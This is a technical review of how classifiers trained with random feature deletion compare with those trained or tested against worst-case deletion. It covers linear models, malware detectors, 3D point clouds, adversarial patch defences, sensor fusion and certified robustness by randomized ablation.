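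The unequal values may also have put FDROP at a disadvantage. The two new methods used the values in training, while FDROP counts every feature equally and so was designed for a different adversary. On Spambase, where most features had similar values anyway, the methods tied. The digit experiments therefore can't separate the benefit of capping the weights from the benefit of accounting for how much each deletion counts toward the adversary's limit.

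The same problem affects the artificial test described at the beginning, in which two features were copies of the label. With both copies missing, the linear program came close to the lowest possible error rate. But Dekel and colleagues had given each copy a value of 10, each ordinary feature a value of 1, and the adversary a budget of 20, exactly enough to delete both copies. The experiment shows that a classifier can learn to do without its best features when the developer assigns values that mark them as especially informative.

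### The missing comparison

The experiments by Dekel and colleagues date from 2009, three years before dropout got its name, and include no classifier trained with random deletion. The later papers include dropout but delete the test pixels at random. None of these experiments therefore tests a linear classifier trained with dropout against worst-case deletion.

| | Tested under random deletion | Tested under worst-case deletion |
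|---|---|---|
| **Trained with random deletion** | Dropout-SVM beats FDROP and the SVM on MNIST with more than 10% of pixels missing | No result |
| **Trained with worst-case deletion** | FDROP beats the SVM on small samples of MNIST and spam | The methods of Dekel and colleagues beat the SVM on all four datasets |

The theory suggests that, under worst-case deletion, a classifier trained with dropout would do better than an ordinary SVM when the data contain redundant features, because dropout spreads some of the weight across them, but worse than a classifier trained for the adversary. Experiments would have to measure the size of these differences, which probably depends on the dropout rate.

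A related technique trains several classifiers on random subsets of the features and combines them. Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006) proposed this for language processing in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*. Their reason was that a few strong features can keep a model from learning good weights for many weaker ones, and the strong features may be missing from the test data. On two language tasks, their combined models performed better than a single model trained on all the features.

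For linear classifiers, averaging the outputs of several models is the same as using one model with the averaged weights. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) cites earlier work in which this averaging made classifiers harder to evade.

### Random subsets and capped weights in malware detection

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* comes closest to filling the gap, since it compares random feature subsets with capped weights under deliberate attack. The classifiers detect Android malware from features that are either present or absent, such as the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. The data contain 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones, and the classifiers use the 10,000 most informative features. The paper compares three linear classifiers:

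- **An ordinary SVM**, as used in an existing malware detector called Drebin.
- **A random-subset classifier**, the average of 50 SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features and 80% of the training examples.
- **A capped SVM**, which limits how large any weight can be.

The random-subset classifier resembles dropout with $\delta = 0.5$, since every feature is hidden about half of the time. But its 50 SVMs are trained separately, each on a fixed subset of the features, whereas dropout draws a new mask for each example and trains a single set of weights.

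Without an attack, the random-subset classifier was the most accurate, detecting more than 96% of malicious apps while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. The other two detected slightly fewer. The capped SVM did best when the attacker knew the weights and could add or remove features. At the same false alarm rate, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes to each malicious app, while the capped SVM's fell to that level only after 15. The capped SVM's detection rate also declined more gradually than the random-subset classifier's.

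The largest weights help explain this. They averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in the random-subset classifier and 0.5 in the capped SVM. An attacker who changes one feature can therefore lower the random-subset classifier's score by about twice as much as the capped SVM's. This matches the earlier calculation for dropout, in which random deletion only partly evened out the weights.

Another experiment in the paper altered the apps with DexGuard, a commercial program that disguises the code of Android apps to protect them from copying, for example by encrypting text and parts of the program. DexGuard removes many code features, but its choice of features doesn't depend on the classifier's weights. The random-subset classifier performed about as well as the capped SVM in this experiment, although it had fallen behind when an attacker targeted the weights. The ordinary SVM usually did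 worse than both, but all three still detected at least 90% of the malware.

The experiment gives little evidence about how random subsets or dropout would fare if the attacker could only delete features. The targeted attack could also add features, and it mostly did so against the ordinary SVM and the random-subset classifier, while the attack on the capped SVM relied more on removal. Adding features is easier in practice, since an attacker can insert code that never runs, whereas removing a permission may stop the malware from working.

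The tuning also favoured the capped SVM. The researchers chose its caps partly by simulating the same kind of attack on validation data, while the random-subset classifier had fixed settings. The MNIST experiments had the opposite bias, because their validation images had random damage like the test images. A different subset size might have produced more even weights, as a higher dropout rate does.

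Researchers could easily run a direct test by training Dropout-SVM at several dropout rates and attacking it the way Dekel and colleagues attacked their classifiers. The test would be most useful if they chose the dropout rate twice, once for accuracy on complete data and once for accuracy under attack. Comparing the two resulting classifiers under attack would show how much of dropout's protection a developer gets without planning for an adversary.

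## Experiments with deep networks

Researchers have trained one deep network on random deletions and another on worst-case deletions, then let an adversary choose what to delete from both. This comparison is missing for linear classifiers. Sorting the inputs by contribution finds the worst deletion for a linear classifier but not for a deep network, so experimenters either estimate which inputs matter most or limit the adversary to a short list of deletions and try them all.

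### Deleting points from 3D shapes

A laser scanner records an object as a *point cloud*, a list of points on its surface with three coordinates each. Here each point is a feature, and deleting it means removing it from the list. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) deleted points from shapes in ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 categories. They represented each shape by 1,024 points and removed up to 200, either at random or by picking the most damaging ones.

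The experiments used three networks. PointNet computes a list of numbers for each point separately, then keeps only the largest value at each position in the list across all the points. PointNet++ applies PointNet to small neighbourhoods and combines the results into descriptions of larger regions. DGCNN links each point to its neighbours and uses the relationships between them.

Calculus can't directly measure the effect of deleting a point, because a point is either present or absent. Zheng and colleagues therefore imagine sliding the point towards the centre of the cloud, where it says almost nothing about the object's shape. The gradient of the loss shows how quickly the loss changes as the point begins to move, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every point at once. A point at distance $r_i$ from the centre gets the score

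$$s_i = -r_i^2\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_i}$$

A high score means that moving the point inwards would raise the loss. The factor $r_i^2$ comes from a rescaling of the distance and gives more weight to points far from the centre. Because a point may matter more once its neighbours are gone, the algorithm deletes the five highest-scoring points, recomputes all the scores and repeats, which takes 40 rounds for 200 points. To check that moving a point to the centre approximates deleting it, the researchers tried both with 100 points, and PointNet gave the same answer in more than 95% of cases.

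The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40. The ranges cover all amounts of random deletion from 0 to 200 points.

| Network | Random deletion | 200 chosen points deleted |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.7% with 200 points deleted | 44.3% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% |

PointNet still classified more than 80% of the shapes correctly after 600 points were deleted at random, but its accuracy was close to zero after 600 chosen points were deleted.

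According to *Noise Injection-based Regularization for Point Cloud Processing* (2021), random deletion does so little harm because it makes the whole cloud sparser but preserves the important geometry. If the base of a lamp has 50 of a cloud's 1,024 points, deleting 200 points at random leaves about 40 of those 50, whereas an adversary can delete all 50. The points that Zheng and colleagues' algorithm deleted formed clusters, and one of the parts it removed was the base of a lamp.

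The networks' poor use of their inputs explains only part of these accuracies. People also mistook some of the damaged shapes for other objects, so the deletions had removed evidence that no training could replace. Deleting points chosen to fool PointNet also considerably lowered the accuracy of the other two networks, which suggests that all three rely on much the same parts of a shape. But when each network faced an attack aimed at it, DGCNN's accuracy was 20 percentage points higher than PointNet's, so the design of the network matters too. Zheng and colleagues suggest that DGCNN copes better because it uses more of a shape's local and global structure.

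The true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the table shows, because the gradient only estimates which points matter. A cruder attack on PointNet, which deletes the points that supply the most maximum values, lowered accuracy only to 58.1%, so testing with that attack alone would have made PointNet seem much more robust than it is.

Deleting the points with the *lowest* scores, which count against the right answer, raised PointNet's accuracy to 91.4%. A developer can't use this method to improve predictions because computing the scores requires the correct label.

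### Did the tested network train with dropout?

If PointNet++ had been trained with random point deletion, its fall to 58.5% would be direct evidence that such training fails against an adversary. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) does describe a form of dropout for points. For each training cloud, the method draws a deletion rate between 0 and 95% and deletes each point with that probability, so training removes nearly half of the points on average. A version of the network trained this way that examined neighbourhoods of several sizes lost less than 1% in accuracy when the test clouds shrank from 1,024 points to 256. A simpler version without dropout failed on sparse clouds, and adding dropout fixed the problem.

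But the network that Zheng and colleagues attacked probably trained without dropout. They used the default settings, with only the points' coordinates as input. The released PointNet++ code leaves dropout off by default, and users have to switch it on to reproduce an experiment that also uses the direction each surface faces. Qi and colleagues' appendix also doesn't list dropout among their changes to the ModelNet40 training data.

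The attack therefore shows that a network with no special training can tolerate losing a random fifth of its points and still fail when an adversary picks which points to remove. It doesn't show how much dropout would have helped. Measuring that would require training one copy of the network with dropout and one without, then attacking each with an attack designed for it.

Qi and colleagues also tested a kind of data loss between random and worst-case. They simulated scans from a camera in the middle of a room, so that surfaces the camera couldn't see were missing and distant ones had fewer points. The multi-scale network with dropout did only slightly worse on these scans than on evenly sampled rooms, while the simpler network without dropout did much worse. The two networks also differ in design, so the gap between them can't be attributed to dropout alone.

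### Hiding the object in a photograph

*Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) compares how trained image networks cope with random deletion of parts of a photograph and with deletion of the object they are supposed to recognise. The paper mainly studies whether such networks learn better if they start with few layers and gain more during training.

Some of these networks are *masked autoencoders*, which are trained to reconstruct images with many patches hidden at random. This training exposes them to a lot of random deletion, but the researchers then added a classifier that they trained on unmasked images. They tested the networks on 12,419 photographs in which people had outlined the main object, replacing either randomly chosen patches or the entire object with a uniform average colour.

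| Network, after long training | Accuracy on complete images | Share of accuracy kept, half the patches hidden at random | Share kept, object hidden | Share kept, background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers | 78.8% | about 52% | 20% | 73% |
| Layers added during training | 79.7% | about 75% | 22% | 80% |

Adding layers during training greatly improved robustness to random deletion but made little difference when the object was hidden. A developer who measured only random deletion would have greatly overestimated the protection against targeted deletion.

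The reverse happened with DINOv3, a network that learns by a different method. Adding layers during training hardly changed its accuracy under random masking, but raised its accuracy from 33.2% to as much as 37.1% when the object was hidden. So accuracy on either test doesn't reliably predict accuracy on the other.

The columns of the table aren't directly comparable because the hidden area differs, and an object may fill much more or much less than half of a photograph. Hiding the object also removes most of the evidence for the label, so a network that still classifies the image correctly must be using the background. High accuracy in that test isn't always desirable, for example if a network predicts "cow" for any image of a meadow. These deletions depend on the content of the image, whereas a worst-case adversary would also use the network's weights.

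### A defence that covers up part of the image

Research on *adversarial patches* compares random and worst-case training much more directly. An adversarial patch is a small region, such as a printed sticker, that an attacker designs to make a classifier misread an image. The attacker can put any pattern in the patch and place it anywhere. PatchCleanser, a defence that Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, is meant to cover the patch with a blank square. It requires a classifier that still works when parts of the image are missing.

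PatchCleanser uses a fixed set of square masks. A patch that fills 3% of an image 224 pixels wide is about 39 pixels wide. One option for this patch size is a three-by-three grid of masks, each 100 pixels wide. Neighbouring masks overlap by 38 pixels, so at least one mask completely covers the patch wherever it is. Another option is a six-by-six grid of masks, each 69 pixels wide.

The defence doesn't know which mask covers the patch, so it classifies the image in up to three steps:

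1. Apply each mask separately. If the classifier gives the same label every time, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that led to a minority label and add every mask in the set as a second one. If the minority label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose that, before the attack, the classifier labels an image correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. The defence will then label the image correctly whatever the attacker does with the patch. One of the masks covers the patch completely, so the image under that mask is the same as it would be without the attack, and the classifier labels it correctly. If all the labels in the first step agree, they must therefore be correct.

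If the predictions disagree and the correct label is in the minority, it passes the second step because the patch stays covered whichever second mask the defence adds. A wrong minority label can't pass, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. So if the correct label is in the majority, no minority label passes, and the third step returns the correct label.

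A developer can check this condition for each test image by applying every pair of masks to the clean image. The share of images that pass is the *certified accuracy*, which is a lower limit on the defence's accuracy under attack. An image passes only if the classifier labels it correctly under the worst pair of masks, so certified accuracy is exactly the classifier's accuracy under worst-case deletion by an adversary who can apply any two masks from the set.

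This test finds the true worst case because there are few enough pairs of masks to try them all: 45 from the set of nine masks and 666 from the set of 36. The deletions are also large. Two of the bigger masks can hide 40% of the image, and two of the smaller ones can hide 19%.

### Searching for the worst pair

*PatchCleanser* trained its classifier to handle masks using *Cutout*, which blanks out squares at random positions. It used two squares, each 128 pixels wide, that could extend past the edge of the image. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that the resulting classifiers sometimes failed even when the masks left a recognisable part of the object visible. It proposed training on the pair of masks that causes the highest loss for each image.

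Finding that pair by trying every pair takes 45 extra forward passes (runs of the network to get a prediction) for each training image with nine masks, and 666 with 36. Saha and colleagues use a search called *Greedy Cutout* that needs fewer passes. It first tries each mask alone and keeps the one with the highest loss. It then tries adding each of the other masks and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. This takes 17 forward passes with nine masks and 71 with 36.

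Their preferred version combines the two sizes. In each round it tries the nine large masks, then the four small masks that together cover the worst large one. The two rounds take 26 passes in total. The network then trains on two copies of the image, one with two large masks and one with two small ones.

A greedy search can miss the worst pair of masks if they do little harm separately but a lot together. For example, a network might recognize a bus with either end hidden but mistake it for a shed with both ends hidden. Worst-case training with this search is therefore approximate, but the final test is exact because it tries every pair.

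### Random masks against worst-case masks

Saha and colleagues took networks already trained to classify images and trained each for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) with one kind of masking. The table gives results for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories, using a 3% patch and the set of 36 masks. "Random masks from the set" means that the pairs of masks used in training were drawn at random from the same set used in the test. ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, while ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

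| Network | Certified accuracy, random Cutout | Certified accuracy, random masks from the set | Certified accuracy, Greedy Cutout | Accuracy without an attack, random Cutout | Accuracy without an attack, Greedy Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 50.9% | 50.3% | 56.6% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| ViT | 58.1% | 58.3% | 62.3% | 83.1% | 82.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.0% | 54.5% | 59.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |

These results cover the case that was missing for linear classifiers, where a model is trained on random deletions and tested against an adversary. Such a network does worse than one trained on approximately worst-case deletions, but its accuracy doesn't collapse. For ViT trained with random Cutout, certified accuracy is 25 percentage points lower than accuracy without an attack. Greedy Cutout raises certified accuracy by 4.2 points, about a sixth of that gap. No training method can close the whole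 gap, because some pairs of masks hide the entire object.

The improvement comes with a 1.1-point drop in ViT's accuracy on images without a patch. If we treat certified accuracy as the accuracy under attack, Greedy Cutout gives more correct answers overall once about a fifth of the images contain a patch. Below that share, random Cutout does better, although a developer may reasonably consider errors caused by an attacker worse than ordinary ones.

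On smaller datasets, certified accuracy often rose more and accuracy without an attack fell less. With ViT, 36 masks and a patch covering 2.4% of the image, certified accuracy rose from 67.5% to 76.8% on photographs of house numbers and from 87.9% to 92.0% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy without an attack fell by 0.1 points on the house numbers and rose by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.

ViT's gain also depended on patch size. On ImageNet, it was only 0.4 points for a 1% patch and 1.9 points for a 2% patch. ResNet gained between 4.6 and 5.7 points at all three sizes.

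### Where the gain comes from

Greedy Cutout differs from PatchCleanser's original training in two ways. It picks the most harmful masks, and it picks them from the same set that the test uses. The second difference could give it an unfair advantage, like the one dropout had in the MNIST experiments. Saha and colleagues separate the two by comparing several ways of choosing masks from the set. These are their results for ResNet on ImageNet, with a 3% patch and the nine-mask test:

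| How training chooses the masks | Certified accuracy | Extra forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| At random, both sizes | 45.1% | 0 |
| By saliency, both sizes | 46.9% | 4 |
| Greedy search, both sizes | 51.2% | 26 |
| Greedy search, large masks only | 51.6% | 17 |
| Exhaustive search, large masks only | 51.6% | 45 |

Random Cutout, which doesn't use the test's masks, reached 45.8% in the same test. Using the test's masks therefore didn't improve random training, and essentially all of the improvement came from searching for the harmful ones. The greedy search did as well as the exhaustive one with less than half the computation.

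The saliency method covers the region that the network appears to rely on most, according to a heat map computed from its gradients. As a shortcut to finding the worst mask, it gained less than two points over random choice. Saha and colleagues suspect that the masks' long, straight edges also cause errors, so the most harmful position depends on how those edges combine with the picture. If so, part of the improvement comes from learning to ignore the edges and wouldn't carry over to inputs that go missing without creating them.

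A more thorough search during training didn't always produce a better classifier. For ViT on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, an exhaustive search of the 36 masks gave a certified accuracy of 70.2%, while a greedy search of the same masks gave 74.3%. On the house numbers, the exhaustive search did slightly better, with 78.1% against 77.9%. Saha and colleagues don't report an exhaustive search of the 36 masks on ImageNet, which would need 666 passes for every image.

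Greedy Cutout also improved ViT's certified accuracy when the test used four-by-four and five-by-five grids, which the network hadn't seen in training, so the gain doesn't depend on using the same masks in training and testing.

The search makes training take roughly five times as long. A backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so training on two masked copies of an image takes about as long as six forward passes. The search adds 26 more. The comparison keeps the number of epochs equal but not the computing time, so random masking might catch up a little with five times as many epochs.

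Cutout also differs from random feature dropout because it removes whole regions of the image, as the test does, while dropout leaves visible pixels scattered throughout. Dropout would probably prepare a network less well for this adversary, because deleting pixels independently rarely removes a whole part of an object, such as the base of a lamp. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of choosing the worst position when training already uses deletions of the right shape.

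The experiment also doesn't compare the networks under random masks, so it can't show which method is better when deletions are accidental. The 2026 traffic-sign patch defence still trains on random masks, so not all developers of patch defences have switched to worst-case ones.

### Training for the worst sensor

Self-driving cars often combine a camera with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The two sensors partly duplicate each other, so one should be able to compensate when the other fails. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, compare training with noise in both sensors at once to training with noise only in the sensor where it does more harm. In most of their tests they corrupt a sensor's readings instead of deleting them, but they are still testing whether it helps to train for the worst failure.

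They begin with a linear model in which the camera supplies one piece of information, $z_1$, the lidar supplies another, $z_2$, and both supply a third, $z_3$. The correct output is $y = \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3$. The model can take $z_3$ from either sensor, with weight $g_1$ on the camera's copy and $g_2$ on the lidar's. As long as $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$, it makes no errors on clean data. If independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ affects everything that one sensor supplies, the expected squared error is

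$$\text{camera noise:}\ \ \sigma^2(\beta_1^2 + g_1^2), \qquad \text{lidar noise:}\ \ \sigma^2(\beta_2^2 + g_2^2)$$

With noise in both sensors, the error is the sum of the two expressions. This sum is smallest when $g_1 = g_2 = \beta_3/2$, so training on noise in both sensors splits the shared information evenly, however much the model depends on each sensor for other information. Training for noise in whichever sensor gives the larger error makes the two errors as equal as possible.

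With $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 2$, $\beta_3 = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the even split gives each copy a weight of 1.5, and the errors are 3.25 for camera noise and 6.25 for lidar noise. Worst-case training moves weight to the camera, giving $g_1 = 2$ and $g_2 = 1$, and both errors become 5. The worst error falls from 6.25 to 5, while the sum of the errors rises from 9.5 to 10. The model already depends on the lidar for $z_2$, so it is safer to get more of the shared information from the camera.

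Kim and Ghosh then trained a deep network to find cars in KITTI, a dataset of recordings from a vehicle on the road. They compared four kinds of training:

- **Clean:** no corrupted data.
- **Both sensors:** corruption in the camera and the lidar together.
- **Alternating:** corruption in one sensor at a time, taking turns.
- **Worst sensor:** corruption in whichever sensor gives the higher loss on the current batch.

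The last three also include clean data in every other batch. Alternating resembles modality dropout and is the closest to random deletion, since the choice of failure doesn't depend on which one does more harm.

The researchers corrupted each sensor in turn and reported the lower of the two average precision scores. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cars and false alarms. One kind of corruption adds strong random noise to the pixels or to the positions of the lidar points. The other is closer to true deletion because it removes three of every four rows of the camera image or 48 of the lidar's 64 laser beams.

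They also tried two ways of merging the sensor data inside the network. One averages the two sets of internal values, and the other learns how to mix them. The table shows the results for locating cars in three dimensions at KITTI's medium difficulty level.

| Training | Noise, averaging | Noise, learned mixing | Missing rows or beams, learned mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.8 | 54.0 | 51.7 |
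| Both sensors | 52.7 | 58.3 | 53.5 |
| Alternating | 57.6 | 55.5 | 53.3 |
| Worst sensor | 62.1 | 60.4 | 57.9 |

Training for the worst sensor scored highest in all three columns, 4.5 to 4.9 points above alternating. In the last column, alternating did no better than corrupting both sensors, so the advantage there came from picking the worse failure, not just from corrupting one sensor at a time.

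The results are less consistent at the other difficulty levels. For easy cars with noise and averaging, alternating and worst-sensor training tied at 71.7. With noise and learned mixing, training with both sensors corrupted did best on easy cars, scoring 74.2 against 68.2 for worst-sensor training. Under noise, the methods often differed by less than a point when the network only had to locate cars on a map seen from above. With missing rows or beams, however, worst-sensor training was ahead at every difficulty level, both in three dimensions and on the map.

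Network design mattered about as much as training. With clean training, replacing averaging with learned mixing raised the score under noise from 41.8 to 54.0, a larger gain than corrupting both sensors during training gave.

All three kinds of robust training lowered accuracy on clean data at medium difficulty. With averaging, the score fell from 72.7 to between 66.7 and 67.6. Worst-sensor training didn't always lower the clean score the most. In the experiment with missing rows or beams, it lowered the score from 67.7 to 66.3, while training with both sensors corrupted lowered it to 61.8.

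Kim and Ghosh suggest that alternating may be good enough when there are only two sensors. Alternating trains on the more harmful failure in half of the corrupted batches, whereas a random choice among PatchCleanser's 666 pairs of masks picks the worst pair once in 666 draws on average. Searching for the worst case should therefore matter more as the number of possible failures grows, if some failures do much more harm than others.

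## Proofs for single inputs from random deletion at prediction time

PatchCleanser can certify an image by trying every pair of masks because its masks come from a short list. If an attacker may change any 8 pixels of a 784-pixel image, there are more than $10^{18}$ possible sets of pixels, too many to check. But if the classifier randomly deletes most of the pixels when it makes a prediction, as well as during training, a short counting argument can prove that no change to 8 pixels alters the result for that image.

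### A vote among mostly deleted copies

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, make many copies of the input, keep $k$ randomly chosen features in each copy and mark the rest as missing. (This $k$ is unrelated to the deletion budget $K$.) A network labels every copy, and the most common label is the prediction. The network trains on images masked in the same way, so its training is close to random feature dropout at a very high rate.

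Suppose an attacker changes $\rho$ of the $d$ features. A copy that happens to keep none of the changed features looks exactly as it would have without the attack, so the network gives it the same label. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose which features to keep, and $\binom{d-\rho}{k}$ of them avoid every changed feature. The attacker can therefore influence at most this share of the votes:

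$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

If a label's share of the vote exceeds $0.5 + \Delta$, it keeps a majority whatever the attacker does to those features.

For an MNIST digit with $d = 784$, $k = 45$ and $\rho = 8$, about 62% of the copies miss all eight changed pixels. The attacker can shift at most about 38% of the votes, so a label with more than about 88% of the votes is safe. With nine changed pixels, the label needs about 91%. With twelve, the attacker can influence more than half of the copies, so even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee that the label is safe. In general, a vote can withstand at most a little under $0.69\,d/k$ changes.

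The attacker may know the network's weights, look at the image first and give the pixels any values, including zero. Randomized ablation covers such an attacker because it deletes pixels at random after the attacker has chosen what to change. The minimax theorem for dropout doesn't cover this attacker.

A few months earlier, Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019) had derived the same count in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features* for votes among classifiers that each use $k$ features. They were concerned with missing values and failing sensors as well as attackers. They also proved that if every classifier uses at least $k$ features, no other way of assigning features to classifiers can reduce the share of votes that the attacker can affect. They warned that when the classifiers are trained on a fixed random sample of subsets, some features will appear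 in more subsets than others, and a strong attacker can learn which ones to target.

### Estimating the vote

There are too many copies, $\binom{784}{45}$, to classify them all, so Levine and Feizi estimate the true vote share. They first classify 1,000 random copies to find the leading label. They then classify 10,000 new random copies and compute a lower limit for that label's true share. This limit has at most a 5% chance of being too high.

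If 8,900 of the 10,000 copies get the leading label, the lower limit is about 88.5%, which is enough to certify 8 pixels. If 8,800 do, the observed share of 88% is still above the 87.8% required for 8 pixels, but the lower limit is about 87.5%, so the certificate covers only 7. More copies would narrow the gap between the observed share and the limit but require more computation.

Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies to the vote over all possible copies, while an actual prediction again uses only a sample of them. Levine and Feizi let the classifier abstain when the sample doesn't clearly separate the top two labels.

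### What the guarantee costs

The table shows their results. The median certificate is the largest number of changed pixels that at least half of the test images provably withstand, counting misclassified images as failures.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Median certificate | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 8 pixels | 96.7% | 99.1% |
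| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 7 pixels | 78.3% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 16 pixels | 61.0% | 76.2% |

The guarantee reduces accuracy only slightly on MNIST, where a few dozen scattered pixels are usually enough to identify a digit, but by about 15 percentage points on the other two datasets. The ImageNet figure of 16 pixels is low mainly because the classifier gets so many images wrong. Among the 61% of images certified for the correct label, the median is 33 pixels, and the maximum possible, from a unanimous vote, is 34.

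Keeping more pixels makes each copy easier to classify but more likely to contain a changed pixel. On MNIST, keeping 100 pixels raised accuracy to 98.8% and halved the median certificate to 4 pixels. Keeping only 10 lowered accuracy to 74.9%, and the median certificate fell to zero because too many copies got the wrong label.

Like the training methods, this method needs redundancy. In the earlier example with one useful blood test among 20, three quarters of the copies that keep five tests lack the useful one, and the predictions on those copies can outvote the rest.

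It also matters that the network can distinguish missing pixels from real ones. Levine and Feizi add colour channels so that a missing pixel looks different from every real colour. A competing method that filled the gaps with random pixel values certified a median of only 4 pixels on MNIST, half as many as their method. Heavy deletion didn't prevent overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on damaged images labelled 99.3% of the damaged training images correctly but only 74.1% of damaged test images.

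The certificates probably understate the real protection. When Levine and Feizi attacked the MNIST classifier with a program that searches for a small set of pixels to change, the median attack needed 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. A better attack might need fewer than 31, but for most images the proof rules out only attacks that change fewer than 9. The gap arises because the proof assumes the network mislabels every copy that contains a changed pixel, when it may well still label the copy correctly. Deletions are especially likely to be harmless, since a network that works with 45 pixels usually works with 44.

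### Why ordinary dropout gives no such proof

Developers switch ordinary dropout off at prediction time, so the network uses every feature to make a single prediction. There is no vote in which copies of the input that omit a changed feature could outnumber those that contain it. Training may have made the network less dependent on each feature, but nothing limits how far one changed feature can move the output.

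Leaving dropout on at prediction time and taking a vote would not give a proof at the usual rates. If each feature is deleted independently with probability $q$, a copy of the input misses all $\rho$ changed features with probability $q^\rho$, and the proof requires this probability to exceed one half. At $q = 0.5$, a single changed pixel appears in half of the copies, so even a unanimous vote certifies nothing. At the 20% rate that Srivastava and colleagues often found best for inputs, it appears in 80% of them. Certifying a prediction against changes to 8 pixels takes a deletion rate of at least 92%. A network trained at 20% would probably classify such sparse copies badly, so a developer who wants the proof has to train the network for heavier deletion.

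### Tighter bounds

Requiring the leading label to keep more than half of the votes is stricter than necessary when the remaining votes are split among many labels. The leading label also wins if it is more than $2\Delta$ ahead of the runner-up. On MNIST with $k = 45$, the first rule guarantees that a label with 78% of the votes still wins after 5 pixels are changed. If the runner-up has 4%, the second rule guarantees this for 7 pixels.

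Levine and Feizi state both rules, but the second needs a good estimate of the runner-up's share to work well. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, estimate the shares of all labels together. With 5 changed pixels, this raised the percentage of images certified as correct from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet. They also certify that the correct label stays among the top three for 78.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 69.2% of ImageNet images.

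Their refinement of the formula made a negligible difference, and they proved that further refinement could gain almost nothing. For a single predicted label, any larger certificate would fail for some network with the same vote shares. The proof applies to any way of changing the pixels, so assuming that the attacker can only delete them doesn't by itself allow a larger certificate, provided that each deletion changes the pixel's value. A larger certificate against deletion would have to use more information about the network than its vote shares.

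### Fixed groups instead of random ones

The guarantee comes from limiting how many votes each feature can affect, which doesn't require randomness. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the features into separate groups and train one small model on each, a method they call *feature partition aggregation*. A changed feature affects only one model, so it can move at most one vote from the leading label to the runner-up. If 45 of 60 models vote for one label and 8 for the next, the lead is 37 votes, and changing any 18 features cannot change the result.

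Mesterharm and colleagues had considered the same kind of split. For equal $k$, an attacker can affect more of the votes with this split than with random subsets, because each attacked feature can affect a different model. With 17 groups of about 46 pixels, 8 changes can affect 47% of the votes, compared with 38% for randomized ablation. However, the split has no sampling error, and one prediction takes 60 runs of a small model instead of many thousands of runs of a large one.

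Hammoudeh and Lowd also add a second round, in which every model chooses between the two leading labels. With it, their median certificate was 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on MNIST, compared with 10 on both for the improved version of randomized ablation. Their accuracy at those settings was lower, at 62.4% against 64.7% on CIFAR-10 and 87.2% against 93.1% on MNIST. At settings that matched ablation's median of 10 pixels, their method was more accurate on both datasets. It certified a CIFAR-10 image in about 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation, but took about ten times as long to train.

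Developers can certify more inputs by carefully choosing which group of features each model receives. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so Hammoudeh and Lowd gave each model pixels spaced evenly across the image. This raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with random groups.

The method also covers an attacker who tampers with the same features during training, such as the owner of one sensor in a network. Randomized ablation gives no guarantee in that case. On two tabular datasets, weather records and house sales, the median certificates were 4 and 3 features, compared with 1 for randomized ablation. These certificates are small, but a single feature in such a table can matter far more than a pixel in an image.

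### Random deletion without a certificate

Three years before randomized ablation, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016) kept random deletion on at prediction time in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*. Their method, *random feature nullification*, sets a random selection of features to zero, runs the network once and returns the answer, without taking a vote over repeated runs.

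They argue that an attacker can't calculate the most damaging change without knowing which features the network will ignore, and that the random mask will erase part of whatever the attacker adds. They call this a theoretical guarantee, but it doesn't establish how many changes a particular program or image is sure to withstand. An attacker could also average over many masks to find changes that work against most of them. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes in its review of the field that adaptive attacks can get around defences that merely hide the gradient.

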